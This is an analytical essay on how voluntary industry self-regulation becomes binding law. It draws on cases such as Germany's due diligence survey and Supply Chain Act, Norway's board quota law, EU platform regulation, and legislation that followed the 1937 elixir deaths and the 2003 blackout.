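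The opponents also lobbied politicians. Because the Commission had made a formal legislative proposal, the Council of national ministers and the European Parliament both had to approve it. The Council dropped the proposal after one round of discussion. Parliament supported it in principle but narrowed the container to fit ships, so it could no longer carry the pallets it was designed for. The Commission restored the original width in 2004, but after a new Commission took office, officials who preferred to leave the choice of transport to the market gained influence. The Commission withdrew the proposal on 25 March 2008, according to Meyer. By then it had reinterpreted existing rules to permit the larger 45-foot containers that shipping companies wanted.

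One of Meyer's two explanations is that not all companies dislike regulation. The companies that designed the container may have welcomed a law that made their competitors use it. Meyer is responding partly to a later restatement of the theory, Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *Governing in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2011), which he quotes as claiming that firms "as a rule" shun public intervention.

His other explanation is that private agreements often depend on keeping most people out. The 1997 design was possible because a small group with similar needs dominated the committee. Other carriers stayed away because taking part required money and expertise, and they could ignore the result. Once the standard seemed likely to become compulsory, they could no longer ignore it. The threat increased the number of veto players, and the legislative procedure gave them more veto points.

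Meyer goes further than his evidence allows when he suggests that the shadow of hierarchy was a "prohibiting condition" for self-regulation. He interviewed 18 people about one case. The committee had already spent almost six years without turning its preliminary agreement into a standard, so it might have failed anyway. The threat also came with a formal proposal, which gave Parliament and the Council a vote. An informal warning would have raised the stakes without letting opponents turn to Parliament and the Council.

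The container and recycling cases may be compatible because the threatened laws differed. A law on PVC threatened the whole industry, which gave companies a common reason to avoid it. A compulsory container standard would have helped the companies that designed it at the expense of others. If so, the threat of a law should encourage voluntary action when firms expect the law to hurt them all, and cause conflict between firms when it would favor some over others. Neither study tests that prediction directly.

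Both studies explain why voluntary schemes arise and how they perform, so they are only indirect evidence on why statutes follow. For example, a study of the PVC recycling agreement does not establish whether legislators would respond to slow progress, though slow progress might give them a reason to act. Héritier and Lehmkuhl do recognize that voluntary arrangements sometimes prepare the way for government. Their clearest example is energy, where informal cooperation led to more formal networks of national regulators. Delegation increased, but the EU did not take over the regulators' powers.

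### Threats against internet companies

Internet regulation includes several cases in which statutes did follow. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) argues that large online platforms are unusually easy to threaten because they depend on a legal privilege that legislators can take away. In 1996 Congress protected them from most liability for what their users post, and the EU adopted similar protections in 2000. Newspapers have no equivalent privilege, so officials have less to threaten them with.

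Some of the threats were explicit. After the 2016 US election, Senator Dianne Feinstein told technology companies to deal with the misuse of their platforms, "or we will". Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, warned of "meaningful financial consequences" if they failed to act. Other evidence comes from timing. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube created a shared database for identifying terrorist material while the European Commission was preparing to review their compliance with the hate-speech code. The legal scholar Barrie Sander concluded that the companies appeared to have timed the database to make regulation less likely.

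Voluntary action didn't prevent legislation for long in Europe. Germany adopted a binding law on illegal online content in 2017, France followed in 2020, and the EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022. The act keeps the basic protection from liability but gives the largest platforms new duties and authorizes the Commission to enforce them. Similarly, in the United States, TikTok's owner moved the default storage of American users' data to servers run by the American company Oracle in 2022, partly to calm fears about its links to the Chinese government, but Congress still passed a law against the company in April 2024.

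The US Congress failed to pass the copyright bills SOPA and PIPA, but major internet companies later adopted some of the bills' provisions voluntarily. The researcher Natasha Tusikov calls these arrangements "secret handshake deals".

These histories are suggestive, but Álvarez Ugarte collected them to show how officials use threats, not to test when threats lead to statutes. The sequence of events in Europe fits more than one explanation. Legislators may have acted because voluntary measures failed, or because concern about disinformation and hate speech had grown too strong for any voluntary measure to satisfy them.

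Most threats may also be invisible to researchers. Court proceedings in *Missouri v. Biden*, a case about federal pressure on social media companies, disclosed many private communications between officials and the platforms. Álvarez Ugarte counted 92 events from 2021 in the trial court's decision. Almost three-quarters were emails (51), meetings (14) or calls (2), which outsiders seldom see. Another 23 were public statements.

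Public and private pressure were also closely connected. In 2021 a White House official sent Facebook an angry private email. Two days later, President Biden publicly accused platforms of "killing people" by tolerating false information about Covid-19. A Facebook executive then wrote to the surgeon general to look for a way to "de-escalate and work together". The dispute looked brief in public, but it was part of a long private exchange.

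The count comes from one lawsuit and one judge's choice of facts, so it is not a representative sample. Critics have accused the trial court of misrepresenting some of the communications, and a majority of the Supreme Court found the record inadequate. Still, the count is a reason for caution when a case study finds no threat behind a voluntary agreement, because officials may have made one privately. Interviews like those Héritier and Eckert conducted reduce this problem if the people involved are willing to talk.

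Álvarez Ugarte's definition, by contrast, risks being too broad. It counts any statement or action in which an official with regulatory power expresses or implies a desire for different conduct, even if the official mentions no consequence. This captures veiled threats that a narrower definition would miss. But officials constantly say what they want companies to do, so almost every voluntary code would count as having followed a threat. To test whether threats cause codes, researchers need a definition under which some codes clearly arose without a threat.

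The direction of political pressure can also change. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, wrote that the Biden administration's pressure over Covid-19 had been "wrong". In January 2025 he announced that the company would stop using fact-checkers in the United States. He presented this as a return to free expression, which Álvarez Ugarte points out matched the demands of senior officials in the new government. Whatever his reasons, a voluntary measure that depends on pressure from one government has little protection once another government wants the opposite.

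### Should agencies threaten instead of making rules?

Regulatory agencies can make threats too, and American legal scholars disagree about whether they should. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends their use in fast-changing industries. When a technology or business model is new, an agency knows little about it and the facts keep changing. A formal rule written then may last for years despite resting on bad information, while doing nothing gives up public influence at a critical stage. A warning is quick to issue and easy to drop. Wu considers threats much harder to justify in settled industries, where agencies know enough to write proper rules.

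The argument resembles Abbott and Snidal's case for using soft law to learn before making binding rules, but here the agency has more control over the process. Firms write a voluntary code themselves, or at least agree to it, whereas an agency that issues a threat decides what conduct it wants and leaves firms to guess what will happen if they refuse.

Brito (2014) replies in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* that Wu presents a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops or begin a rulemaking and later abandon it. American law already provides for emergency rules in urgent cases. Brito also objects that threats give regulators power without predictable procedures to limit it.

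Wu sees the Madison River case as a successful threat, while Brito sees it as the enforcement of one official's personal edict. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech calling on internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications of their choice. The FCC had made no rule requiring this, but it investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. In 2005 the company settled and paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

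The norm then hardened in stages. The FCC adopted a policy statement based largely on Powell's freedoms in 2005, and in 2007 it asked for public comment on whether it could enforce the statement. In 2008 it found that Comcast, a much larger company, had violated the statement. Comcast challenged the decision, and in 2010 a federal appeals court overturned it because the FCC lacked authority over the company's internet service. Later that year, after formal notice and comment, the FCC issued similar requirements as binding rules, which Verizon also challenged.

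Brito uses this sequence to argue that the FCC could have held its inquiry first. The contrast between the two companies also supports his concern about legal limits. Madison River settled, so no court ruled on whether the FCC had the power it was using until the agency confronted a company willing to litigate. Álvarez Ugarte considers such resistance rare and proposes that officials keep records of their communications with companies and disclose them regularly, so that outsiders can detect abuse without waiting for a lawsuit.

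Brito also corrects the chronology of another of Wu's examples, which involved rayon clothing that sellers advertised as bamboo. Wu wrote that warning letters from the Federal Trade Commission led to formal action against manufacturers, but the agency charged four manufacturers in August 2009 and sent its letters to 78 retailers in January 2010. The example is poor evidence that threats can replace enforcement, because the earlier cases had shown that the agency would act and probably gave the letters much of their force.

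Brito gives less weight to the delay his alternative can cause. An inquiry can take years, and companies may continue the disputed conduct in the meantime. Madison River settled within about a year of Powell's speech, whereas the FCC took six years to issue binding rules. The value of the faster result depends on how much harm the blocking would have done and how confident the agency could be in 2004 that it was asking for the right thing.

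## Official monitoring and documented noncompliance

Some governments have gone beyond vague warnings and announced in advance what they will measure, by what date, and what law will follow if firms fall short. In its full form, this route from a voluntary commitment to a statute has six steps:

1. Firms or the government set a measurable goal. Nobody can calculate a failure rate for a promise to "act responsibly".
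2. A public body measures what firms do. If the industry measures itself, its critics will doubt a good result and it can avoid publishing a bad one. Outside researchers can do the measuring, as some have for AI companies' commitments, but governments can more easily ignore findings they did not commission.
3. The government sets a deadline. Without one, firms that have missed the goal can always reply that they are making progress.
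4. The government announces the consequence before anyone knows the result. Otherwise a shortfall only opens a debate about whether it matters. The PVC industry had a recycling target, a deadline and annual figures, but only a weak threat behind them.
5. The public body publishes the shortfall. Ministers who oppose a law can otherwise keep the result to themselves.
6. Lawmakers pass a bill or bring a waiting statute into force. If they don't, the next industry has less reason to believe a similar threat.

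### Germany's survey of human rights due diligence

In December 2016 the German government adopted a national action plan on business and human rights. The government expected companies to practice due diligence, which means looking for harm to people in their own operations and supply chains and acting to prevent it. It expected each company to have a policy statement, a procedure for identifying harm, measures against it, public reporting and a way for people to complain.

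The plan also set a target: by 2020, at least 50% of companies based in Germany with more than 500 employees were to have all five elements in place. According to the Federal Foreign Office's *Final Report of the NAP Monitoring* (2020), the plan said only that the government would consider further action, possibly including legislation, if the target was missed. The governing parties, the conservative CDU/CSU and the center-left SPD, made a firmer promise in their March 2018 coalition agreement. If a review found voluntary commitment insufficient, they wrote, "we will introduce appropriate legislation at the national level".

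The Foreign Office (Auswärtiges Amt) hired a consortium led by the audit firm EY to do the monitoring. The ministry's interim report on the decisive survey, *Zwischenbericht Erhebungsphase 2020* (2020), counts 7,396 companies within the plan's definition. The consortium sent an online questionnaire to a random sample of 2,254 of them, grouped by size and sector. It needed at least 363 replies for a representative result and received 455, a response rate of 20.2%.

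Analysts then compared the answers with public information, looked for contradictions and contacted companies that had agreed to follow-up questions. They did not visit companies or verify that the procedures worked. A company that lacked an element still counted as compliant if it adequately explained why.

Only 13–17% of companies complied. The consortium gave a range because it used four methods to correct for the kinds of company that replied. A similar survey in 2019 found 17–19%, but the Foreign Office attributes the apparent fall mainly to better data for those corrections.

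### Who counted as compliant

Ten ministries had to agree on the scoring rules, so any one could block them. Their disagreements delayed the 2019 survey by about three months. Members of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, cited a report in *Der Spiegel* that the chancellor's office and the Economics Ministry were trying to soften the survey. Other members asked whether the results would include a category of "almost compliers", which Economics Minister Peter Altmaier had reportedly demanded.

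The ministries added two categories. Companies "on the right track" had good practices but did not meet every requirement, and companies "with implementation plans" had concrete plans to comply by the end of 2020. Germanwatch, a campaign group, objected that these categories made the difference between passing and failing less clear. It also objected to the government's decision to leave out incomplete questionnaires, which the government had earlier planned to count as failures.

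*Verwässern* (2020), by the Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, a campaign for a supply chain law, presents letters the campaign obtained through freedom of information requests. In August 2019 Altmaier wrote to the German chambers of commerce listing "significant improvements" his ministry had won. Fewer questions would count towards the score, companies would have more room to explain gaps, incomplete forms would not count, and a statistical check for bias would be postponed. The Federation of German Industries also welcomed the compromise, but in January 2020, after the first bad result, it and three other business associations criticized the criteria and asked for extensive changes.

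The campaign also disputed the number of replies, citing an employers' association that reported 596 returned questionnaires, 141 more than the official count. According to the ministry's interim report, the consortium counted every form companies submitted, and the software would not accept incomplete ones. The higher figure may include forms that companies started but could not submit, though neither document explains the difference.

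These disputes could not have changed the result, because the table uses the top of each official range and treats all 141 disputed forms as coming from companies that complied, which is a very generous assumption.

| Who counts as a complier | Highest share of companies |
|---|---|
| Companies that met or adequately explained all five elements | 16.5% |
| Those, plus companies on the right track or with implementation plans | 28.6% |
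| Those, plus all 141 disputed forms | About 45% |

The rule that companies had to satisfy all five elements was less controversial but mattered more. Most failed because they did not analyze risks beyond their own operations or act on what they found. On two of the other elements, more than half of companies passed in both surveys, so a government that had asked only about those two would have reported success.

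The low response rate is a more serious weakness, because companies that cared about human rights were probably more willing to answer. Forum Menschenrechte's *Stellungnahme zum dritten Zwischenbericht des Monitorings deutscher Unternehmen zur Erhebungsphase 2020* (2020), a statement by a network of human rights groups, notes that two-thirds of the companies that replied had a human rights policy, compared with 48% of the whole sample, which implies a share of only about 43% among those that did not reply. The consortium could correct for policies and other observable characteristics, but not for unobserved differences in commitment. It concluded that the true share of compliers was no higher than the published range and might be lower. The bias therefore strengthens the finding that companies had failed.

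Voluntary participation also gave business groups some power over the fifth step. In February 2020 an official of the main employers' federation told the Economics Ministry that the federation would not encourage companies to take part unless the method changed. With fewer than 363 replies, the government would have had no representative result to publish. Other associations, including the Federation of German Industries, soon urged companies to take part, and the survey went ahead with small wording changes.

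### The Supply Chain Act

The German government did not legislate immediately after the first survey, which found that fewer than a fifth of companies had complied. In December 2019 Labor Minister Hubertus Heil and Development Minister Gerd Müller announced this result and said they would draft the main points of a law. They planned to present them on 10 March 2020 but canceled the presentation at short notice, reportedly under pressure from the chancellor's office. Business associations had argued that the government should wait for the second survey.

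The second result came in July 2020. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Monitoring of the National Action Plan on Business & Human Rights*, Heil and Müller declared that the coalition's promise now applied, and Chancellor Angela Merkel announced her support for a law. The Bundestag passed the Supply Chain Due Diligence Act in June 2021, and it took effect in 2023.

The act made due diligence binding, but it covered far fewer companies than the action plan and dropped some of the voluntary standard's demands. According to Linklaters' *German Parliament passes Supply Chain Due Diligence Act*, the act applied at first to companies with at least 3,000 employees and from 2024 to those with at least 1,000. SWP (2021), a foreign policy institute in Berlin, put the first group at about 600 companies, compared with more than 7,000 in the survey. The government's draft also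 concentrated on companies' own operations and direct suppliers, whereas companies had lost marks in the survey for ignoring the rest of the supply chain. According to the legal scholar Klein, breaking the act's duties creates no separate ground for suing a company for damages.

In April 2025 the CDU/CSU and SPD, which had promised legislation in 2018, agreed to abolish the act. Linklaters' *The German coalition agreement* (2025) explains that they planned to immediately remove the reporting duty and later replace the rest of the act with a law implementing the EU's due diligence directive. Companies would still have legal duties in the meantime. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Align, Yes, But Also Enforce* (2025) accepts the case for common European rules but warns that Germany must keep its ability to enforce them.

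### Norway's conditional statute

Germany's parties promised to write a law if companies failed. Before the deadline, Norway's parliament had already passed a law that would take effect if companies missed the goal.

In June 2003 the government adopted a bill requiring women and men each to hold at least 40% of the seats on company boards. At the time, women held 7% of board seats in private companies, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Nordic women get a shot at boardroom equality* (2003). Parliament approved the law in December 2003. State-owned companies had to comply without a voluntary phase. For privately owned public limited companies, which can offer shares to the public, Eurofound's *Government proposes gender quotas on company boards* describes an evaluation by 1 July 2005, followed by two years to comply if the law proved necessary.

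Official figures show that the great majority of public limited companies had missed the goal. Statistics Norway's *Long way to go before 40 per cent target is reached* (2005) found that only 17% met the rule for shareholder-elected directors, while 45% met the rule for employee-elected directors. A background note on the law, *Representation of both sexes on company boards* (2008), cites a lower Statistics Norway count of 68 out of 519 companies (13.1%), which may include only companies that met both rules.

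Researchers and politicians have described the voluntary phase differently. Teigen (2015), who calls the law "threat" legislation, writes that women's representation rose between 2003 and 2005 but stayed far below 40%. In EUobserver's *Voluntary female quotas do not work Norway says* (2011), a Norwegian minister arguing for binding quotas in the EU claimed that it had risen only from 5% to 6%. Her starting figure conflicts with the 7% reported in 2003. The employers' confederation responded to the new rules by starting Female Future, a training and networking program for women who might join boards.

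The rules took effect for new companies on 1 January 2006 and for existing ones in 2008. Companies that still refused to comply risked compulsory dissolution. The Local later reported that women held 43% of the seats on the boards of large listed companies. On company boards in general, most of which the law did not cover, women's share had risen only from 15% to 20% in twenty years. The two groups differ in size and visibility, so the law may not explain the whole gap. But for voluntary change to explain it, large companies would have had to change much faster than the rest.

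Norway's threat failed to produce early compliance, which is surprising because official measurement, a firm deadline and a law already on the books should make a threat very strong in the economic models. The models can still explain this, because the voluntary goal was the same as the legal requirement. If the voluntary measure and the law would each cost a company 100, and the law has a 90% chance of taking effect, the threat inequality implies that the company will spend at most 90 on the voluntary measure, so it refuses.

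Companies also lost little by waiting. A company that ignored the goal in 2005 had two more years to find directors, and its refusal hardly affected whether some 500 others would meet it. A conditional statute gives companies more reason to act early if the voluntary goal is easier to meet than the law, or if companies that comply early receive a benefit that others don't. Publishing each company's result could also help. Germany kept results anonymous to encourage companies to answer, so a company risked little embarrassment by failing.

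### The EU disinformation code

In 2018 online platforms and advertisers signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, which included commitments on political advertising, fake accounts and access to data for researchers. The EU's action plan of December 2018 required the European Commission to assess the code after its first twelve months, and national media regulators helped monitor it. But the code had no equivalent of Germany's 50% or Norway's 40%.

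The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) could not report a failure rate because there was no agreed measure of success. Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation* lists the lack of performance indicators and shared definitions among the shortcomings the Commission found, which concerned the code's design as much as the companies' conduct.

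Without a numerical measure, officials could draw different conclusions from the same year of experience. EU Neighbours' *Disinformation* quotes Commission Vice President Věra Jourová as saying, "The time has come to go beyond self-regulatory measures." In EEAS's *Disinformation*, a press release from the EU's diplomatic service, her colleague Thierry Breton praised the code as an example of effective cooperation with technology companies. The European Commission's *Assessment of the Implementation of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), a separate study, concluded that the code had produced positive results.

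The Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, three months after publishing its assessment. At most, the assessment influenced the parts of the act that deal with disinformation. Ursula von der Leyen had promised such an act in July 2019, when she was a candidate for Commission president and the code's first year had not yet ended. The act also deals with illegal content, online marketplaces and much else that the code never covered.

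The code became part of a system of co-regulation. In June 2022 signatories agreed on a more detailed version, with indicators to measure their performance. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, and to pay for independent audits. In February 2025 the Commission recognized the revised code as a code of conduct under the act, and from July 2025 the audits also covered signatories' commitments. Joining remains voluntary, and Twitter left in 2023, but the largest platforms must still assess and reduce systemic risks if they leave.

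### A monitored scheme that lapsed

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal had monitoring but no firm threat of legislation. The Department of Health launched it in 2011 and invited companies to sign pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Companies chose their own pledges and reported their own progress each year. Ministers presented the deal as an alternative to regulation and did not say what results would lead them to legislate.

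Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine evaluated the deal for the department and found that many of the companies' actions on food were already under way when they signed or would probably have happened anyway. This finding did not establish a breach, because a company in England could keep its pledge by continuing with its existing plans. In Germany, a comparable finding would have meant that companies had missed the government's goal.

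The deal faded after the 2015 general election, and no statute replaced it as a whole. In 2016 the government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, which later became law, so ministers were willing to regulate one of the deal's subjects. But the deal had not included a levy as the penalty for missing a soft drinks target.

The comparison with Germany suggests that an announced consequence matters, but the two schemes differed in other ways. The English pledges were numerous and often vague, companies supplied most of the information, and the governing coalition had never jointly promised to legislate. Any of these could explain why the evaluation had so little effect on legislation.

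### Did the shortfall cause the law?

Norway's parliament passed the law eighteen months before the deadline with only one party against, so the measurement cannot have created the majority. It did determine whether the law was needed, because if most boards had reached 40% by July 2005, the government would have had little basis for bringing the rules into force. Passing the law early also protected it from a change of government. After the September 2005 election, the new government only had to activate a law its predecessor had proposed.

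Germany's promise was more fragile because it depended on one coalition acting before the next election. Business associations asked the government to let the survey period run until the end of 2020. The Initiative Lieferkettengesetz, an opponent of the associations, believed they wanted to push the debate into the election year of 2021, when there would be too little time to pass a law. The timetable was certainly tight.

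The German government presents the survey as a direct cause of the law. On its website CSR in Deutschland, it says that fewer than a fifth of companies had met their responsibilities, so voluntary commitments were not enough, and that the coalition had promised to act. But two ministers wanted a law before the decisive survey began, and an almost identical result in 2019 had not led to one. By July 2020 the deadline for measurement had arrived, and opponents could no longer ask the government to wait for the final survey. The shortfall seems to have mattered because the CDU/CSU had already accepted the test and the consequence of failing it, even though parts of the party disliked the law.

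The fight over the scoring rules supports this explanation. Business associations and the Economics Ministry would have had little reason to spend months on the wording of a questionnaire if they thought the result was irrelevant. The associations also pressed conservative members of parliament to reject a supply chain law whatever the survey found, so a bad result would not have changed their own position. They apparently feared it would influence others in the government. Merkel's announcement after the 2020 result is consistent with this, although it does not show whether the survey persuaded her or made an existing promise harder to break.

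## Crises as a trigger

A disaster can force lawmakers to judge a voluntary scheme without the advance notice that a monitoring deadline gives. Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, traces this pattern back to the nineteenth century, when mining accidents prompted workplace safety rules and railroad accidents prompted mandatory safety equipment.

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) calls it a "commonplace assertion" among scholars that new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. According to *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), Carpenter and Sin also complained that hardly anyone had examined the assertion.

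### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that people in government often pay attention to a problem only after a push from what he called a focusing event, which may be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. In his theory, problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately, and major change becomes possible when all three come together for a short time.

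A disaster can bring a problem to the top of the agenda, but it doesn't supply a workable bill or a majority to pass it. Attention usually fades before officials can draft a complicated law from scratch. The theory therefore predicts that a statute will follow mainly where someone has already worked out a proposal and a sponsor is ready to promote it.

Kingdon's definition was loose. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed it to sudden, relatively rare events that cause harm or reveal a risk of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. A narrow definition makes the theory easier to test. Carpenter and Sin's examples of supposed triggers include journalism and slow epidemics as well as sudden disasters such as the Bhopal gas leak, and if all of these count as crises, a researcher can find one before almost any statute.

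Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 Exxon Valdez spill caused highly visible damage and ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil spill legislation. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less concrete results, which Birkland attributes to its intangible effects and to already polarized politics.

In a later paper, Birkland called his original theory "rather mechanistic" and questioned its suggestion that disasters lead policymakers to learn more about the underlying problems. If he is right, lawmakers may pass a bill after a disaster without addressing what caused it.

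### How to test a claimed crisis effect

Anyone who credits a crisis with a statute should be able to answer four questions:

1. Had someone drafted the bill before the crisis? If so, the crisis may explain when lawmakers passed it, but not why the proposal existed.
2. Did votes change afterwards? The best comparison is between votes in the same chamber on similar bills.
3. Does the text address the cause? A new clause aimed at the cause, missing from earlier drafts, is good evidence that the crisis influenced the law.
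4. Did similar crises at other times or in other places produce nothing? If they did, something besides the crisis must help explain the statute.

Focusing-event theory predicts that a draft of the law will exist before the crisis. Finding one is therefore consistent with the theory, but it weakens the popular account in which shocked lawmakers see a problem for the first time and invent a solution.

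### Elixir sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

In the fall of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died in the United States after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The manufacturer had dissolved a useful antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture's safety. The law did not require safety tests or government approval before a company sold a new drug. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938.

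The American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, attributes the law's passage to the deaths. It says that mothers of young victims wrote to President Roosevelt and that women's organizations supported the strongest possible legislation.

The campaign for a new law began long before the elixir deaths. *Part II*, the Food and Drug Administration's history of the 1938 act, describes how the agency found a receptive president in Roosevelt, who took office in 1933. The agency wanted food standards, authority over cosmetics and medical devices, clearer inspection powers and a ban on false therapeutic claims. Senator Royal Copeland sponsored the bill, and the Senate passed a version in March 1937, about six months before the deaths.

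The votes are therefore weak evidence of a crisis effect, at least in the Senate. A years-long dispute over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police drug advertising had also held up the bill until Congress gave the job to the commission in March 1938. That settlement might have allowed the bill to pass even if nobody had died.

The changes to the bill's text are much better evidence of the crisis's effect. The Senate's 1937 bill did not require companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Lawmakers added that requirement after the deaths, closing the gap that had let the elixir reach patients. The Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* calls the act the first law to require drug testing before sale. Testing had previously been voluntary.

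Earlier injuries had not been enough to get the bill passed. The FDA began publicizing harm from other products in 1933, including an eyelash dye that blinded some users, but the law took another five years. The elixir deaths probably caused the requirement to test new drugs and may have sped up the rest of the act. They can't explain why the act also covered cosmetics and food standards, which the FDA had wanted all along.

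### The 2003 blackout and electricity reliability

For decades, American and Canadian power companies followed voluntary rules from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) on how to operate the electricity grid safely. A blackout in 1965 had helped to create this soft law. Lawmakers proposed a federal reliability statute in 1967, and the industry formed NERC the next year.

Voluntary rules became harder to sustain once the industry opened to competition. The number of power sales between regions rose from 25,000 in 1995 to 2 million in 2000, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions*. A NERC spokeswoman told the journal that people had "an economic incentive not to follow the rules". Abbott and Snidal give this kind of opportunism as a reason for binding law. NERC, which wrote the rules, itself wanted them to become binding,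 and its general counsel urged senators to act at once to keep the grid reliable (Cook 2001, *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook*).

The Congressional Record shows that the Senate passed a separate reliability bill in June 2000. The vote was unanimous, but the House never took up the bill, a former Senate committee economist recalled in Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy bill, blackout inquiry to top DC September agenda*. Similar provisions then went into much larger energy bills. On 12 August 2003, congressional researchers Abel and Parker (2003) reported in *Electricity* that both chambers had passed versions of H.R. 6, an energy bill that would create an organization to set and enforce mandatory reliability standards.

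On August 14, 2003, large parts of the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the outage affected 50 million people and cost the United States $4–10 billion. The first major line failed at 15:05 after touching an overgrown tree, and two more lines hit trees within the hour. The local utility, FirstEnergy, did not respond in time because its alarm software had stopped working and its operators didn't know.

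NERC's investigators found seven violations of its voluntary policies. Four concerned FirstEnergy, which failed to return the system to a safe state within 30 minutes, warn its neighbors, use its analysis tools or give its operators adequate monitoring equipment. The other three concerned regional organizations that were supposed to oversee the grid.

However, the task force said some of these findings were uncertain because the rules were too vague. NERC had no defined requirements for managing trees near power lines, although contact with trees caused the loss of all three lines. The rules needed greater precision as well as greater obligation, because penalties for breaking the existing ones might have led FirstEnergy to buy better equipment but would not have created a rule on trees.

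The task force also blamed NERC's weak position. NERC was funded ultimately by the companies it oversaw, and a company that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. The task force's first recommendation was to make reliability standards mandatory, with penalties. It asked Congress to enact the provisions already in H.R. 6 and a similar Senate bill.

The blackout did draw attention to the issue. In September 2003, the Los Angeles Times article *Support Surges for Electricity Reliability* predicted that a measure NERC had sought for several years would gain support. The votes show a smaller effect than that headline suggests. The table combines figures from Abel and Parker with those in two Congressional Research Service reports, *Summary of Electricity Provisions in the Conference Report on H.R. 6* and *Electric Utility Provisions in House-Passed H.R. 6, 109th Congress*.

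| Date | Action on the energy bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April 2003 | House vote | Passed, 247–175 |
| 31 July 2003 | Senate vote | Passed |
| 14 August 2003 | Blackout | |
| 18 November 2003 | House vote on the final text | Passed, 246–180 |
| 21 November 2003 | Senate vote to end debate, which needed 60 votes | Failed, 57–40 |
| 28 July 2005 | House vote on a new final text | Passed, 275–156 |
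| 29 July 2005 | Senate vote on the same text | Passed, 74–26 |

Three months after the biggest blackout in North American history, the bill had one fewer supporter in the House and five more opponents than before it. The votes show that a popular provision can fail when it is part of a disputed bill. They don't measure support for reliability standards alone, because the bill covered energy policy in general and its contents changed between votes.

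According to Electricity Forum's *Utilities Still Fumbling a Year After Blackout*, the bill stalled in the Senate mainly over whether to protect makers of a fuel additive from lawsuits about polluted groundwater, an issue unrelated to blackouts. Some Democrats proposed passing the reliability provisions separately, but Republican leaders kept them in the larger bill, perhaps because the provisions made that bill harder to oppose. The blackout had strengthened the case for the standards, but veto players could still block the bill.

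Negotiators dropped the protection for the additive makers in 2005, and President Bush signed the Energy Policy Act on 8 August, almost two years after the blackout. The act left the technical rules to a reliability organization supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC gave that role to NERC in 2006 and approved its first 83 mandatory standards in March 2007. They became enforceable that June and included a rule on trees near transmission lines. The statute increased obligation and delegation, but much of the precision came later.

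Earlier blackouts had not led to mandatory standards, but they had some influence. An outage in August 1996, for example, cut power to 7.5 million people in the West after lines sagged into trees, and investigators recommended closer attention to tree growth. In the following two years, expert panels advising NERC and the Department of Energy recommended mandatory standards, and the bills that Congress considered from 2000 onwards built on that work. The 1996 outages may have done more than the 2003 blackout to produce the proposal for mandatory standards.

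The idea of mandatory rules predated the 2003 blackout, and the blackout did not quickly produce a majority for them. It may still have kept provisions for such rules from being dropped during two years of failed energy bills, and it probably gave regulators more reason to demand strict standards afterwards.

### Deepwater Horizon

Soft law can harden after a disaster without a new statute. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the damaged well for 87 days. Since 1993 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, had published a recommended practice for managing offshore safety, which advised companies to analyze hazards, control changes to equipment, train workers and audit the results. Federal regulators encouraged but did not require companies to follow it.

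In October 2010, less than six months after the explosion, the federal offshore regulator incorporated the practice by reference into a binding rule and gave companies until November 2011 to comply. The regulator had proposed in 2009 to make four parts of such a program compulsory, but after the disaster it required the whole program. As with the 1938 drug law, the change between drafts is the best evidence that the crisis made a difference.

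Congress did much less about offshore safety. The House passed a bill with new safety requirements in July 2010, by 209 votes to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. The RESTORE Act of 2012 sent most of the civil penalties from the spill to the Gulf region for environmental and economic recovery but did not impose comparable safety duties on drilling companies.

The 2010 spill was far larger than the Exxon Valdez spill and also killed people, yet only the Exxon Valdez spill led to a major federal statute on oil pollution. The size of a disaster is evidently a poor guide to what Congress will do. The new rule may have weakened the case for a statute, or the Senate may have been too divided to pass one anyway.

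Existing legal authority also made a large difference. The offshore regulator could bind drilling companies under a statute Congress had passed decades earlier, so the voluntary offshore standard became binding within months. FERC had no such general power over grid reliability in 2003. The task force urged FERC to use whatever authority it had, but warned that many of the companies that needed to comply were not fully subject to that authority. The voluntary grid standard therefore could not become binding until Congress acted.

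### How responses to crises vary

The comparative volume *Policy Shock* studies oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, greater transparency, reorganized agencies and tighter standards. The concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, explains that the contributors mainly asked how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does.

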